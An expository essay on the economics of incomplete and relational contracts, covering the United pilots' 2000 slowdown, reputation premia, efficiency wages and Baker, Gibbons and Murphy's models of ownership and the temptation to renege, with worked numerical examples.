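# How incomplete contracts hold without courts: relational contracts, reputation and termination, and whether AI agents can rely on them

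## Why contracts have gaps and what holds the parties to them

An incomplete contract does not specify what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete. An employment contract sets hours and salary but specifies little about care or initiative. A supply contract may fix a price but leave open what happens when the buyer needs a rush order. A court can enforce only the formal contract, the part of the agreement that an outsider can check against the facts. The parties depend on each other for the rest, and economists explain much of their cooperation by what each side would lose by breaking its word, such as later orders, a job or a good name. A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) traces the economic idea to papers by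 Telser in 1980 and by Klein and Leffler in 1981, though Macaulay had already found the behaviour in 1963 by interviewing American businesspeople. Those economists were writing about people and firms, which leaves the question of whether the same losses can make AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, keep their agreements.

In the summer of 2000, United Airlines suffered delays and cancellations when its pilots withdrew cooperation that their contract did not require. The pilots ordinarily accepted overtime flights they could have turned down, and waived contract rules on rest and duty hours when the schedule needed it. United had promised in 1998 to seek a "seamless" new contract that would take effect when the old one became amendable in April 2000. When April came without a deal, the pilots' union told its members to "fly the contract". Federal judge Joan Lefkow (2008) found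 in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International et al*, a later suit between the same parties, that pilots had refused overtime, stopped granting waivers, taken longer over pre-flight checklists and refused to depart with minor equipment problems. In late August United agreed to raises of 30 to 40 percent, and the next day delays and cancellations fell to near-normal levels.

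United Airlines estimated in its annual report for 2000 that the year's disruptions cost it $700 to $750 million in revenue. That estimate includes losses from bad weather and air traffic control limits, so the slowdown cost at most that much. CNNfn's *UAL loss tops estimates* (2000) attributed a third-quarter loss of $64 million before special items, against a profit of $359 million a year earlier, to flight cancellations during talks with pilots and mechanics. The timing of the disruptions is better evidence of the slowdown's effect than either figure, because a pay deal would not end bad weather on the day it was reached.

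### Why the gaps are there

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if its terms depend less on how the future turns out than the parties would like, and gives the usual reasons for this. The parties may fail to foresee an event or be unable to describe it in advance. Writing every event into the contract may take too much work. An airline, for example, could not list every minor fault with which a captain should still be willing to take off. A court may also be unable to establish what happened.

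Most of the theory of relational contracts rests on that difficulty of proof. An outcome is observable but not verifiable when the parties can see it themselves but cannot prove it to a court, or when proving it would cost too much. A restaurant owner can taste whether the supplier sent good fish, but would struggle to prove it to a judge eight months later. In moral hazard, by contrast, neither the court nor the principal, the party that wants something done, can see the effort of the agent, the party that does it.

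A court can also sometimes verify a pattern across thousands of acts when it could not verify a single one. One pilot's refusal of one overtime flight proves nothing. But when United sued over a similar campaign in 2008, it brought statistics on delays, refusals and sick leave, and the union's coded messages. Judge Rovner (2009), writing for a federal appeals court in *UAL v. Air Line Pilots Association, I, et al*, accepted this as clear proof and upheld an injunction against working to rule and concerted refusals of voluntary flying. The ruling applied a labour statute, the Railway Labor Act, so it does not carry over to ordinary commerce.

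Some gaps are deliberate. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when some aspects of performance are unverifiable, the parties often do best to leave some verifiable aspects unspecified too. In Rasmusen's example, an employer who pays a salesman by sales volume will not get him to help the other salesmen, because the contract cannot reward help, and the employer might do better to drop the sales clause. An open term can also serve as a threat. A buyer who can see poor quality but cannot prove it can leave the size of next year's order open and respond to bad work with a small order. If the contract fixed the order, the seller could skimp and still be paid.

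Written terms can also do damage. In a passage that the economist Bolton quotes, Klein observes that a party may use a court's enforcement of the explicit contract to carry out a hold-up, which means pressing for better terms once the other side depends on the deal. United's pilots used the letter of their contract in a similar way, but without going to court.

### Could a cleverer contract fill them?

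Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, object that rational parties have less reason to leave gaps than the theory assumes. Parties who cannot describe future events can still base a contract on what those events will be worth to them, and fill in the physical details when the time comes. They only need a rough idea in advance of how likely the various payoffs are. But they may not report honestly what the events are worth to them. If the price rises with the value the buyer declares, the buyer will want to understate it.

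Maskin's remedy is a challenge procedure. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100 but declares a value of 60. The seller, who knows the true value, may challenge the declaration. The buyer must then pay the seller a fine and choose between walking away at no further charge and buying the machine at 80. A buyer who values it at 100 will buy, which reveals the lie, because a buyer who valued it at 60 would walk away. If the buyer walks away, the challenge has failed, and the seller pays a penalty of twice the fine. If the fine is large enough, the seller will challenge every lie and no honest declaration. The buyer therefore tells the truth, and neither side pays a fine or penalty.

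The usual objection is to the penalty. It has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would have a reason to walk away even after lying. But when the penalty falls due, the buyer and seller would both rather cancel the clause and share the money. Hart and Moore (1999) made this case against Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*. In their model, as Maskin describes it, the parties cannot bind themselves against renegotiating, and there are so many possible states of the world that a mechanism does no better than having no contract at all. Maskin replies that if the parties dislike risk, they can replace the penalty with a large coin-flip bet between themselves, which hurts the seller badly and is worth nothing on average to the buyer.

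The counterargument works in theory, but it doesn't explain why firms do not sign such contracts. Maskin does not claim that his procedure resembles anything in use, though he thinks auctions and options share some of its logic. He also grants that real people may not be able to forecast their payoffs as well as the procedure requires. Tirole (1999) describes the underlying problem as a tension between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that transaction costs stop them from writing complete contracts. This seems to weaken the theory of relational contracts only modestly, because the theory needs only that people leave unverifiable matters to each other, which they plainly do.

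### Who punishes a breach

An informal sanction is a loss that someone imposes without a court.

| Sanction | Who imposes it |
|---|---|
| Ended trade | The other party, by dealing elsewhere |
| Worse terms | The other party, through smaller orders, a worse price or an end to favours |
| Dismissal | The employer |
| Damaged reputation | Outsiders who hear of the breach and become wary |
| Exclusion from a group | Members of a trade, community or workforce acting together |

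Acting alone, a wronged party can end trade, worsen the terms or dismiss someone. Reputation and exclusion work only if other people hear of the breach and act on it.

United's pilots stayed in their jobs but withheld favours until the airline paid, a much milder response than the permanent break that most models assume. They also put pressure on each other. Lefkow found that pilots who took overtime that summer saw their names posted on bulletin boards, often with derogatory comments, and got warning calls at home. Group pressure can therefore sustain a campaign to disrupt a bargain as well as the bargain itself.

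### The basic condition

In a simple example, a principal and an agent deal with each other repeatedly. Each period, the agent does a job that costs it 30 in effort and is worth 40 to the principal, who has promised a bonus of 30 on completion. Both can tell whether the job was done well, but a court cannot. If either breaks the agreement, they never cooperate again, and each gets its outside option, the value of its best alternative to the relationship, which here is zero. The surplus, their joint gain over those alternatives, is 10 a period, and a bonus of 30 leaves all of it with the principal.

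Once the agent has done the job, the principal could simply keep the 30. This immediate gain from breaking a promise is the reneging temptation. Against it stands the loss of 10 in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, 10 received next period is worth 10/(1 + r) today, 10 in the period after that is worth 10/(1 + r)², and the whole stream adds up to

10/(1 + r) + 10/(1 + r)² + 10/(1 + r)³ + … = 10/r.

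The promise is credible only if 10/r is at least 30, so r can be at most one third. Many papers use the discount factor δ = 1/(1 + r), the value today of 1 received next period, and in those terms δ must be at least 0.75. For any reneging temptation R and any surplus s per period, the condition is

R ≤ s/r = δs/(1 − δ).

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, at every point, without outside enforcement.

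The limit of one third applies to r, the rate per period, and a period lasts from one job to the next. For parties who deal monthly, the limit hardly matters. At 10 percent a year, a job that comes up every three years gives r = 0.331, just inside the limit, and one that comes up every four years puts r above it.

The limit on r is the same however the two divide the surplus, provided they adjust the bonus to match. Suppose the principal pays a fixed salary of 16, which a court will enforce, and a bonus of 18, so that the agent gains 4 a period and the principal 6. At r = 1/3, a principal who withholds the bonus loses future gains worth 6/r = 18, which is just enough to make it pay. An agent who shirks saves 30 in effort but loses the bonus of 18 and future gains worth 4/r = 12, which also total 30. Malcomson gets the general result by adding the two parties' conditions. The payments between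 them cancel, leaving the condition that the joint future gain must cover the cost of doing the job. Levin extends this rule to much more general settings. Imperfect monitoring lowers the limit on r. If the principal catches shirking only half the time, the joint future gain must cover 60 instead of 30, so r must be no more than one sixth.

### Better alternatives and a known end

Suppose a rival now offers the principal a deal worth 4 a period. The surplus from the old relationship falls from 10 to 6. At r = 0.25, the principal used to have 40 at stake, which was enough to make the promised bonus of 30 credible. It now has only 24 at stake, so the promise is no longer credible, even though neither party has become less honest or less patient. The two may still manage a smaller job with a smaller bonus if that leaves enough surplus.

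The alternative that counts here is the one a party has after breaking its word. Malcomson distinguishes this from what the party would get if the relationship ended for innocent reasons, and reputation works by making the first worse than the second. If the rival would hear about the unpaid bonus and withdraw its offer, the principal again has 10 a period to lose. Competition can remove the incentive to keep a promise, because a supplier has nothing to lose by cheating if free entry will compete away its future profits. Something therefore has to keep continued trade profitable. Malcomson suggests investments specific to the relationship, what the parties have learned about each other, or other traders' wariness of anyone whose past dealings ended for no apparent good reason.

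The sum 10/r also holds only if the dealings never end. Suppose instead that both parties know the tenth job will be the last. Once it is done, the principal has no future dealings to protect and keeps the bonus. The agent foresees this and does not do the tenth job. But then nothing the principal does after the ninth job can affect the tenth, so the principal gains nothing by paying the ninth bonus. The agent foresees this too and does not do the ninth job. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, so the two never cooperate. The result is the same whether they are very patient (δ = 0.99) or much less so (δ = 0.5).

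An uncertain end harms cooperation much less than a known one. If each job is followed by another with probability p, the principal discounts the future by pδ instead of δ, and the condition becomes pδ ≥ 0.75. With δ = 0.95, cooperation survives if the chance of another job is at least 79 percent. The unravelling also requires that both parties know the end date, that each trusts the other to reason back from it to the first job, and that no outsider is watching. A builder may still do the last job for a client properly, because the next client will ask this one for a reference.

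## Dismissal and lost custom as sanctions in the early models

Ending a relationship punishes only someone who earns more inside it than outside. A waiter who could start tomorrow at the same pay across the street loses nothing when the restaurant fires him. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) stated the general rule that a party ends an agreement if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Anyone who relies on the threat of termination therefore has to leave the other side something to lose. Economists call what a party earns above its outside option a rent. The rent is that party's share of the surplus, and the early models are largely about where it comes from and why competition does not remove it.

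### Paying extra for quality

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces, such as one about the taste of a hamburger. They assume that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and stop buying from it. Even then, a firm that sells at the competitive price, which just covers the cost of good quality, will always cheat. It earns nothing above cost on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Customers foresee this and pay only for the quality they can check before buying, so no firm supplies anything better.

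The remedy is a higher price. Suppose a firm can save 20 by selling poor goods as good ones for one period, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A premium of 2 a period above the cost of good quality is worth 2/0.1 = 20 from the next period on, just enough to keep the firm honest. If the premium were 1, the firm would lose only 10 by cheating, so it would cheat. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" and find the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

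A higher price also makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat collects the premium too and will want to sell as much as possible before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler show that the loss from cheating usually grows faster than the gain. At an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium will be high enough to deter cheating unless a cheat would increase its output by more than 20 times what it would sell honestly. Money is an exception because printing more of it costs almost nothing, and they use this to explain why governments usually supply it.

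The interest rate here covers the time between purchases, so customers need to pay a smaller premium for things they buy often. Franchise chains exploit this because a traveller may never return to one roadside restaurant but may soon stop at another in the same chain. A bad meal therefore loses the chain sales sooner than it would an independent owner.

If firms earn a premium, others will want to enter. Newcomers cannot undercut the existing firms, because customers who know what good quality costs will take a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. They compete instead by spending on things that are valuable only while they keep their customers, such as a sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit the shop. In the example, a newcomer will spend up to 20 on its brand, because that is what the future premiums are worth. It then earns no more than a normal return, but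 still loses 20 if it cheats. This works only if the firm cannot get the money back. If it could resell its fittings for 15, cheating would cost it a net 5, and the premium would have to rise to 3.5 a period.

The firm stays honest to protect its future premium, not the money it has already spent, which is gone either way. But the spending is informative to the many customers who do not know a firm's costs and cannot tell how large its premium is. A firm that has paid a celebrity a large fee for an endorsement must expect to earn the money back on later sales. This would explain why firms publicise such fees, and why a celebrity need not use the product. Klein and Leffler also point out that generic brands had 7 percent of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 percent for children's aspirin, where poor quality would matter more to the buyer. That fits the theory but is weak evidence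 for it, because anxious parents might buy a familiar brand whether or not its maker had more to lose.

A company can also create a rent by contract. A franchisee who lets standards slip saves money, but the brand's owner bears much of the damage. Klein (1995) argues in *The economics of franchise contracts* that franchise contracts deal with this by giving the franchisee a stream of premiums to lose, rather than by specifying a measure of good performance. Klein and Leffler describe a related device, in which the franchisor owns the land and the franchisee pays for the fixtures on it, so a franchisee who loses the franchise also loses the fixtures. But this arrangement also gives the franchisor a reason to terminate a good franchisee.

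### Unemployment as a penalty

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, apply similar reasoning to jobs. In their model, employers face moral hazard because they cannot observe effort directly and catch shirkers only some of the time. An employer who catches a shirker dismisses him, because he would shirk again if kept on at lower pay. All workers are identical, so dismissal carries no stigma.

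| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage | To be found |
| e | What it costs a worker to work properly | 10 |
| q | Rate at which an employer catches a shirker | 1 |
| b | Rate at which workers leave jobs for other reasons | 0.2 |
| a | Rate at which unemployed people find jobs | Depends on u |
| z | Unemployment benefit | 0 |
| r | Interest rate | 0.1 |
| u | Unemployment rate | Varies |

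All of these except u are per year, and q = 1 means that a shirker lasts a year on average. Let J be the rent a worker loses when dismissed, which is how much better off the worker is with a job than without one. Shirking saves e a year but brings a risk q of losing J, so a worker will make the effort only if qJ ≥ e. J must therefore be at least e/q, which is 10 in the example.

The wage determines J. An honest worker gets w − e a year, and an unemployed one gets z. The difference between them lasts until the first loses the job anyway or the second finds one, so

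J = (w − e − z)/(a + b + r).

Putting this into J ≥ e/q gives the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r).

When unemployment is steady, as many people find jobs as lose them, which makes a + b equal to b/u. The condition then becomes

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(b/u + r).

At 10 percent unemployment, a spell without work lasts nearly seven months on average, and the wage must be at least 31. At 5 percent it lasts about three months, and the wage must be 51. At 1 percent the wage must be 211. With full employment no wage is high enough, because anyone who loses a job immediately finds another at the same pay.

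Unemployment arises because each firm raises its wage to give its workers something to lose. Once all firms have done so, none pays more than the others, but they all hire fewer people at the higher wage. Workers then fear dismissal because jobs are hard to find. If an extra worker adds 31 a year to a firm's output, unemployment settles at 10 percent. The unemployed would work for 30, but firms won't hire them at that wage because they know that they would shirk. An unemployment benefit reduces what workers lose when they are dismissed, so it raises the wage that firms must pay, even if it has no effect on how hard people look for work.

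Shapiro and Stiglitz do not think the need to deter shirking is the main cause of unemployment in practice. They expect it to matter most in lower-paid manual work. In other jobs, dismissal already does workers a good deal of harm, because they have to move house or lose the use of skills that only one employer values, and future employers may think less of them. Where that harm is large, it takes less unemployment to keep people working.

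### Could workers put down a deposit?

Carmichael objected in 1985 that a worker could instead post a bond, a deposit that the employer keeps if it catches the worker shirking. In the example, a bond of 10 would replace the rent. The wage could then fall until a job was no better than unemployment, and nobody would be out of work against their will. A fee for getting the job would have much the same effect.

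Shapiro and Stiglitz had already raised two objections to having workers post a bond. Workers may not have the money, and borrowing it does not help much, because a worker who can default on the loan has little to lose. More seriously, the employer could accuse an honest worker of shirking and keep the bond, and no outsider could tell who was right. Pay that rises with seniority works like a bond, since workers accept low pay now in return for high pay later. It has the same weakness, because the employer can dismiss them just before the high pay starts. An employer's reputation for fairness offers some protection, but applicants often know little about past dismissals and cannot tell which ones were justified.

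Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, assume that employers are completely honest and still find that deferred pay cannot replace an up-front bond, because new workers have nothing yet to forfeit. Suppose a worker could earn 20 a year elsewhere, values shirking at 10 a year, and faces the same risk of getting caught as before. Ignoring interest, the worker needs 10 at stake. Even if the firm holds back all pay until retirement, the worker takes half a year to build up that stake and shirks until then. In their basic model the firm does best to add 10 to the worker's career pay, so that the worker has enough at stake from the first day.

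But the firm gains almost nothing by paying the extra 10. Without it, the firm pays 800 over a 40-year career for 39.5 years of real work, or 20.253 per year worked. With it, the firm pays 810 for 40 years of work, or 20.250 per year. Small changes to the model can reverse this result, and Akerlof and Katz list several. The firm may pay no premium if shirkers still produce something and careers are long, if productivity rises quickly enough over a career, or if new workers can start in jobs that are easy to monitor. So they show convincingly that deferred pay differs from a bond, but much less convincingly that firms must pay more than the market wage.

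Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, find that contracts with explicit bonds cannot be self-enforcing if the firm cannot credibly commit to an acceptable level of employment.

MacLeod and Malcomson's *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (1989) seems to give the best answer. A court can see that a job has ended but not who caused it to end, because an employer can make the work unbearable until the worker quits, and a worker can behave badly enough to get fired. A bond that the worker forfeits when the job ends therefore gives the employer exactly as much reason to end the job as it gives the worker to keep it. The bond can move some of the surplus from the worker to the employer, but it cannot reduce the surplus that the agreement needs. This assumes the employer is as ready to cheat as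 the worker. An employer whom everyone could trust with the money, like the one in Akerlof and Katz, would not have this problem.

### High wages or bonuses

Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that an employer pays a fixed wage and dismisses shirkers. An employer can also promise a bonus and pay it once the work is done. In *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, Bull (1987) showed that an employer's reputation inside the firm can support informal agreements like this, even if outsiders never learn how it treats its workers. MacLeod and Malcomson explain that this can work even though every worker eventually retires, provided each generation learns enough about how the firm treated the last.

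MacLeod and Malcomson then worked out every combination of pay and effort that a self-enforcing agreement can support when a court can verify only payments and whether someone has a job. A high wage and a bonus are two ways to enforce the same effort. In the earlier example, the job costs 30 in effort and produces 40, the outside options are zero, and the interest rate is one third, the highest at which any agreement can hold.

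Suppose the employer pays a fixed wage of 40 and dismisses anyone who shirks. The worker gains 10 a period. Shirking saves 30 now but loses future gains worth 10/r = 30, so the worker has just enough reason to make the effort. The employer breaks even and cannot cheat, because a court will enforce the wage. With no wage and the bonus of 30 described earlier, the employer gains the 10 a period and is the one who can cheat. In both cases, the party who can cheat needs a rent from the relationship to have a reason not to. This rent can be smaller at a lower interest rate. At 10 percent, a wage of 33 is enough to stop the worker shirking, and the employer keeps the other 7.

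The 1989 paper does not settle which of the two a firm will use. In its model of a whole labour market, almost any division of the surplus can persist. Unemployed workers and unfilled jobs can even exist at the same time if each side expects the other to cheat.

In a retrospective with the same title, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) describe their later work, which adds a social norm that favours making as many matches as possible. The rent then goes to whichever side of the market is more plentiful, although scarcity usually brings better terms. Someone in short supply can cheat and find a new partner at once, so termination does not threaten them. When workers outnumber jobs, a dismissed worker may wait a long time for another job, so employers can rely on high wages and the threat of dismissal. When jobs outnumber workers, dismissal is no longer a threat, but an employer who loses a worker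 may struggle to fill the post and so has a reason to pay the bonuses it has promised.

The cost of creating jobs helps determine whether jobs or workers are scarce. Where that cost is high, as in industries that need expensive machinery, the model predicts fewer jobs than workers and therefore high wages. MacLeod and Malcomson give the Ford Motor Company's five-dollar day as an example. Where the cost is low, as in many services, the model predicts bonuses, and sales workers do often get them. Neither example is a strong test of the model. Sales, for instance, are easier to count than most work, which alone would be a reason to pay salespeople by results.

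### Mistakes, disputes and suppliers

All of these models assume nobody punishes honest performance by mistake. Klein and Leffler's customers never disagree about the quality they received, and Shapiro and Stiglitz's employers dismiss only real shirkers. MacLeod and Malcomson assume worker and employer both see exactly how well the work was done. Real managers make mistakes. If the employer in the unemployment example also dismissed honest workers at a rate of 0.2 a year, shirking would raise the risk of dismissal by only 0.8 a year, and the rent would have to rise from 10 to 12.5.

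Bonuses lead to disputes as well as mistakes. A worker who gets no bonus may not know whether the employer thought the work was poor or just wanted to keep the money. If the worker quits every time this happens, they will eventually end a relationship that both wanted to continue. If the worker never quits, the employer can stop paying bonuses.

These models also do little to explain the difference between an employee and an outside supplier. MacLeod and Malcomson's retrospective uses a single model for both. Malcomson points out that in the version usually called the employment model, the person doing the work cannot withhold it until paid. That is true of a day's labour or a haircut. But an independent firm that makes car parts can keep them until the customer pays, or sell them to someone else. An employee who makes the same parts from the employer's materials can usually do neither. An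 employer can therefore refuse to pay a promised bonus and still have the parts, while a customer who refuses to pay an independent supplier may have to go without them.

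## Baker, Gibbons and Murphy on ownership, formal pay and the temptation to renege

Employers can also offer pay that a court will enforce, and a manufacturer can choose whether to employ the people who make its parts or buy the parts from another firm. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy built two models of how these formal choices affect informal promises. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), they combine a formal bonus with a promised one and show that the two can work together when neither would work alone, but that a good enough formal contract can make every informal promise impossible to keep. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), they show that ownership affects how tempting it is to break a promise, so a company might buy a supplier, or sell one off, to make its promises credible.

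### A formal bonus beside a promised one

The pay model grew out of a case study of Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Its workers got about half their pay from a piece rate. The rest was a year-end bonus, which supervisors set by judging each worker's dependability, output, quality, ideas and cooperation. A court could verify how many pieces a worker made but not how well he cooperated. Firms that pay only for what a court can verify often regret it. Sears, for instance, paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the plan in 1992.

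In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a worker's effort raises the chance of a success that is valuable to the employer. Both of them can observe success, but a court can verify only a second measure. Effort affects this measure a lot on some days and hardly at all on others, although it is equally useful to the firm every day. The worker knows which kind of day it is before starting, but the employer does not. A formal bonus has to be based on the measure, so the worker works too hard on days when effort affects it a lot and not hard enough on days when it doesn't. The more this effect varies, the smaller the formal bonus should be.

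The following example scales up the numbers behind one of their graphs. A success is worth 1,200 to the employer. A worker who would receive the full 1,200 for a success would choose a level of effort that gives a one-in-six chance of success. That effort yields 200 on average and costs the worker 100, so the job creates 100 a period. The worker could get 24 elsewhere, and the interest rate is 8 percent. The employer sets the fixed salary so that the worker is just willing to take the job, and keeps the rest. With large bonuses this salary is negative, so the worker pays to have the job, which few real employers could demand.

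Suppose first that there is no formal measure. For the job to create the full 100, the employer would have to promise a bonus of 1,200. But the relationship earns the employer only 76 a period, which is worth 76/0.08 = 950, so it would rather keep the 1,200. The largest bonus it can credibly promise is 833, and the job then creates 91.

Now add the formal measure. Let M be what the job would create with the best formal bonus alone, and let b be the promised bonus as a fraction of 1,200. With both bonuses in use, the job creates

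T = 100 − (100 − M)(1 − b)².

The promise is credible only if

1,200b ≤ (T − max{M, 24})/r.

The term max{M, 24} represents the outcome after the employer breaks a promise. The worker will no longer trust the employer's promises but will still accept a formal bonus. If M is above 24, the employer can continue with formal pay alone. If M is below 24, formal pay cannot cover what the worker could get elsewhere, so the job ends.

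| Created by the formal bonus alone (M) | Largest credible promised bonus | Created by both together (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 833 | 91 |
| 20 | 878 | 94 |
| 24 | 884 | 95 |
| 40 | 480 | 78 |
| 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 |

Until M reaches 24, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable but doesn't help an employer who has broken its word. The employer can therefore promise a larger bonus, and formal and informal pay are complements. Above 24, each improvement also raises what the employer can earn after breaking its word, so the bonus it can credibly promise shrinks and the two kinds of pay become substitutes. When M reaches 52, no promise is credible, and the job creates 52 instead of 95 even though the measure has improved. The employer would be better off with no measure. Looking back on the model in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022)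 suggest that the parties might gain by making the data too costly to collect.

In some cases, neither bonus works without the other. At an interest rate of 9 percent, no promised bonus is credible alone, and a formal bonus with M = 20 is not worth using alone because the worker costs 24. Using both makes a promised bonus of 673 credible and creates 85.

Employers can also use judgement to adjust the formal measure itself. If a supervisor finds out afterwards how easy the measure was to move that day, the employer can promise a higher rate for days when it was hard to move, which cancels the distortion. But the employer also owes the most on those days and is most tempted not to pay. Baker and colleagues find that an employer facing this temptation should set the formal rate a little too high, so that it overpays on easy days but has less to promise on hard ones.

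Lincoln Electric fits the idea that formal pay can support a promise. Its bonuses took about half of its profits before tax and bonuses, so it was strongly tempted not to pay them. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, partly because of the piece rate, so it also had a lot to lose. Baker and colleagues see the opposite process at IBM, which moved towards measured targets and gave up its policy of lifetime employment as its prospects worsened. At O. M. Scott, a former division of the conglomerate ITT, a debt-financed buyout brought clearer financial targets, and bonuses that depended on a superior's judgement also grew. These cases are consistent with the model but are weak tests of it. The O. M. Scott buyout, for example, also brought in new owners, who might have wanted stronger incentives of every kind.

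### Four ways to get a part made

The ownership model is about who holds the goods when payment is due. Each period, an upstream party uses an asset, such as a machine, to make a good that a downstream party wants. Whoever owns the asset owns the good. The upstream party is an employee if the downstream party owns the asset, and an independent supplier if it owns the asset itself.

The good is worth Q to the downstream party and P in its best use elsewhere, and P is always lower than Q. Both parties can observe these values, but a court cannot verify them. Only the upstream party sees its own effort, which affects the chances that Q and P turn out high. Baker and colleagues compare four arrangements, calling dealings without promises "spot" and those with promises "relational".

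| | Downstream party owns the asset | Upstream party owns the asset |
|---|---|---|
| No promises | Spot employment: the employer takes the good and pays nothing for its quality | Spot outsourcing: the two haggle over the price |
| Promises | Relational employment: the employer promises a bonus | Relational outsourcing: the buyer promises a price |

Under spot employment, the worker expects no reward for anything a court cannot check, and so makes no effort on it. Under spot outsourcing, the supplier can threaten to sell elsewhere for P. The buyer and supplier split the gain from trading with each other, Q − P, so the price is P + ½(Q − P) = ½(Q + P). The supplier gets only half of any increase in Q, so it puts too little effort into raising Q. It also gets half of any increase in P, so it spends effort making the good more attractive to other buyers, even though it won't sell to them. If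 it wastes enough effort this way, even spot employment is better.

### What each side gains by breaking its word

Let T be the value the two parties create in a period while they keep their promises, and F the value they would create in a period after a breach. Baker and colleagues assume that after a breach the parties never trust each other's promises again. The parties then choose whichever spot arrangement creates more value, and one sells the asset to the other if necessary. F is therefore the same whoever owned the asset at the start.

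Take employment first, with a promised bonus b that depends on Q and P. An employer who doesn't pay still has the good and saves b. It will pay only if b ≤ D/r, where D is what it gains each period by keeping the relationship going. This has to hold for the largest bonus it might owe. If b is negative, the worker owes a penalty and will pay it only if −b ≤ U/r, where U is the worker's gain per period. This has to hold for the smallest b. The two gains add up to T − F, so adding the conditions gives

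max b − min b ≤ (T − F)/r.

Whenever this holds, some fixed salary will divide the gain so that both parties keep their word.

Under outsourcing, a buyer who refuses the promised price b must haggle and pay ½(Q + P) anyway, so it saves only b − ½(Q + P). A supplier who refuses to sell at the promised price gains ½(Q + P) − b. The same steps lead to

max[b − ½(Q + P)] − min[b − ½(Q + P)] ≤ (T − F)/r.

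Ownership changes only the temptation to renege, on the left-hand side of each condition. The right-hand side is the same in both, because the same promise produces the same effort whoever owns the asset.

Suppose Q is either 100 or 60 and P is either 50 or 20. The upstream party gets a bonus of 40 when Q is 100 and nothing when it is 60. This bonus rewards improvements in Q at their full value and gives the upstream party no reason to work on P. Under employment, the temptation is 40. Under outsourcing, suppose the buyer also promises a base price of 40. A different base price would change every row of the table by the same amount, so the spread would stay the same.

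| Q | P | Promised price | Haggled price | Promised minus haggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The buyer is most tempted to renege when the good suits it very well but other buyers would pay little for it, because it can then save 20 by haggling. The supplier is most tempted when the good suits this buyer badly but is worth a lot elsewhere, and it then gains 15 by reneging. The total temptation is 35, which is less than under employment because the buyer cannot simply take the good.

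If P is instead 55 or 5, the haggled price varies more. The buyer can then save up to 27.5 and the supplier can gain up to 17.5, so the temptation under outsourcing rises to 45. Under employment the temptation is still 40, because the employer owns the good regardless of what others would pay for it.

| P | Temptation under employment | Temptation under outsourcing | Future surplus, valued today | Ownership that sustains the promise |
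|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 20 | 40 | 35 | 38 | Outsourcing only |
| 55 or 5 | 40 | 45 | 42 | Employment only |

For a bonus that rewards Q in full, the temptation to renege under employment equals the range of Q. Under outsourcing, it equals half the sum of the ranges of Q and P. The promise is therefore easier to keep under outsourcing if P varies less than Q, and under employment if P varies more. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that a company should first work out which promise it needs, then choose the ownership that makes that promise easiest to keep.

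### Why a firm cannot copy the market

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied the boundaries of firms, asked what limits their size. If a firm could run each division like an independent business and step in only where the market would do badly, mergers would never do harm, and one enormous firm would end up doing everything. Williamson concluded that this kind of selective intervention must be impossible.

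In the ownership model, a company that buys its supplier cannot use promises to copy the spot market. Suppose it promises to pay the former owner exactly what he or she would have got by haggling, ½(Q + P). In the first example this payment ranges from 40 to 75, so the temptation to break the promise is 35. But the promise only produces the same effort as the spot market. If the company breaks it, the two can return to the spot market and be no worse off together. Breaking the promise therefore puts no future surplus at risk, so the promise fails however patient they are. Likewise, two separate companies cannot use promises to copy spot employment.

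Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, extend this result to cases where a court can enforce part of the deal. In their example, an outside expert meets the written specification for a project and also develops a valuable by-product that the contract does not mention. The expert can threaten to sell the by-product elsewhere, which an employee usually cannot do. A firm can copy the incentives that come from the written contract but not those that come from haggling. They present this as a warning to managers who charge their divisions market prices or try to make employees feel like owners.

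A firm can still improve on the market. Suppose each unit of some task adds 2 to the good's value to the downstream party and 1 to its value elsewhere. A supplier with equal bargaining power gets 1.5 a unit by haggling, which is too little. A patient firm might promise its employee something closer to 2, and the extra surplus would give it a reason to keep the promise. Selective intervention can therefore work if the firm's promises improve on the market by enough to outweigh the temptation to renege.

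### Good fallbacks and volatile prices

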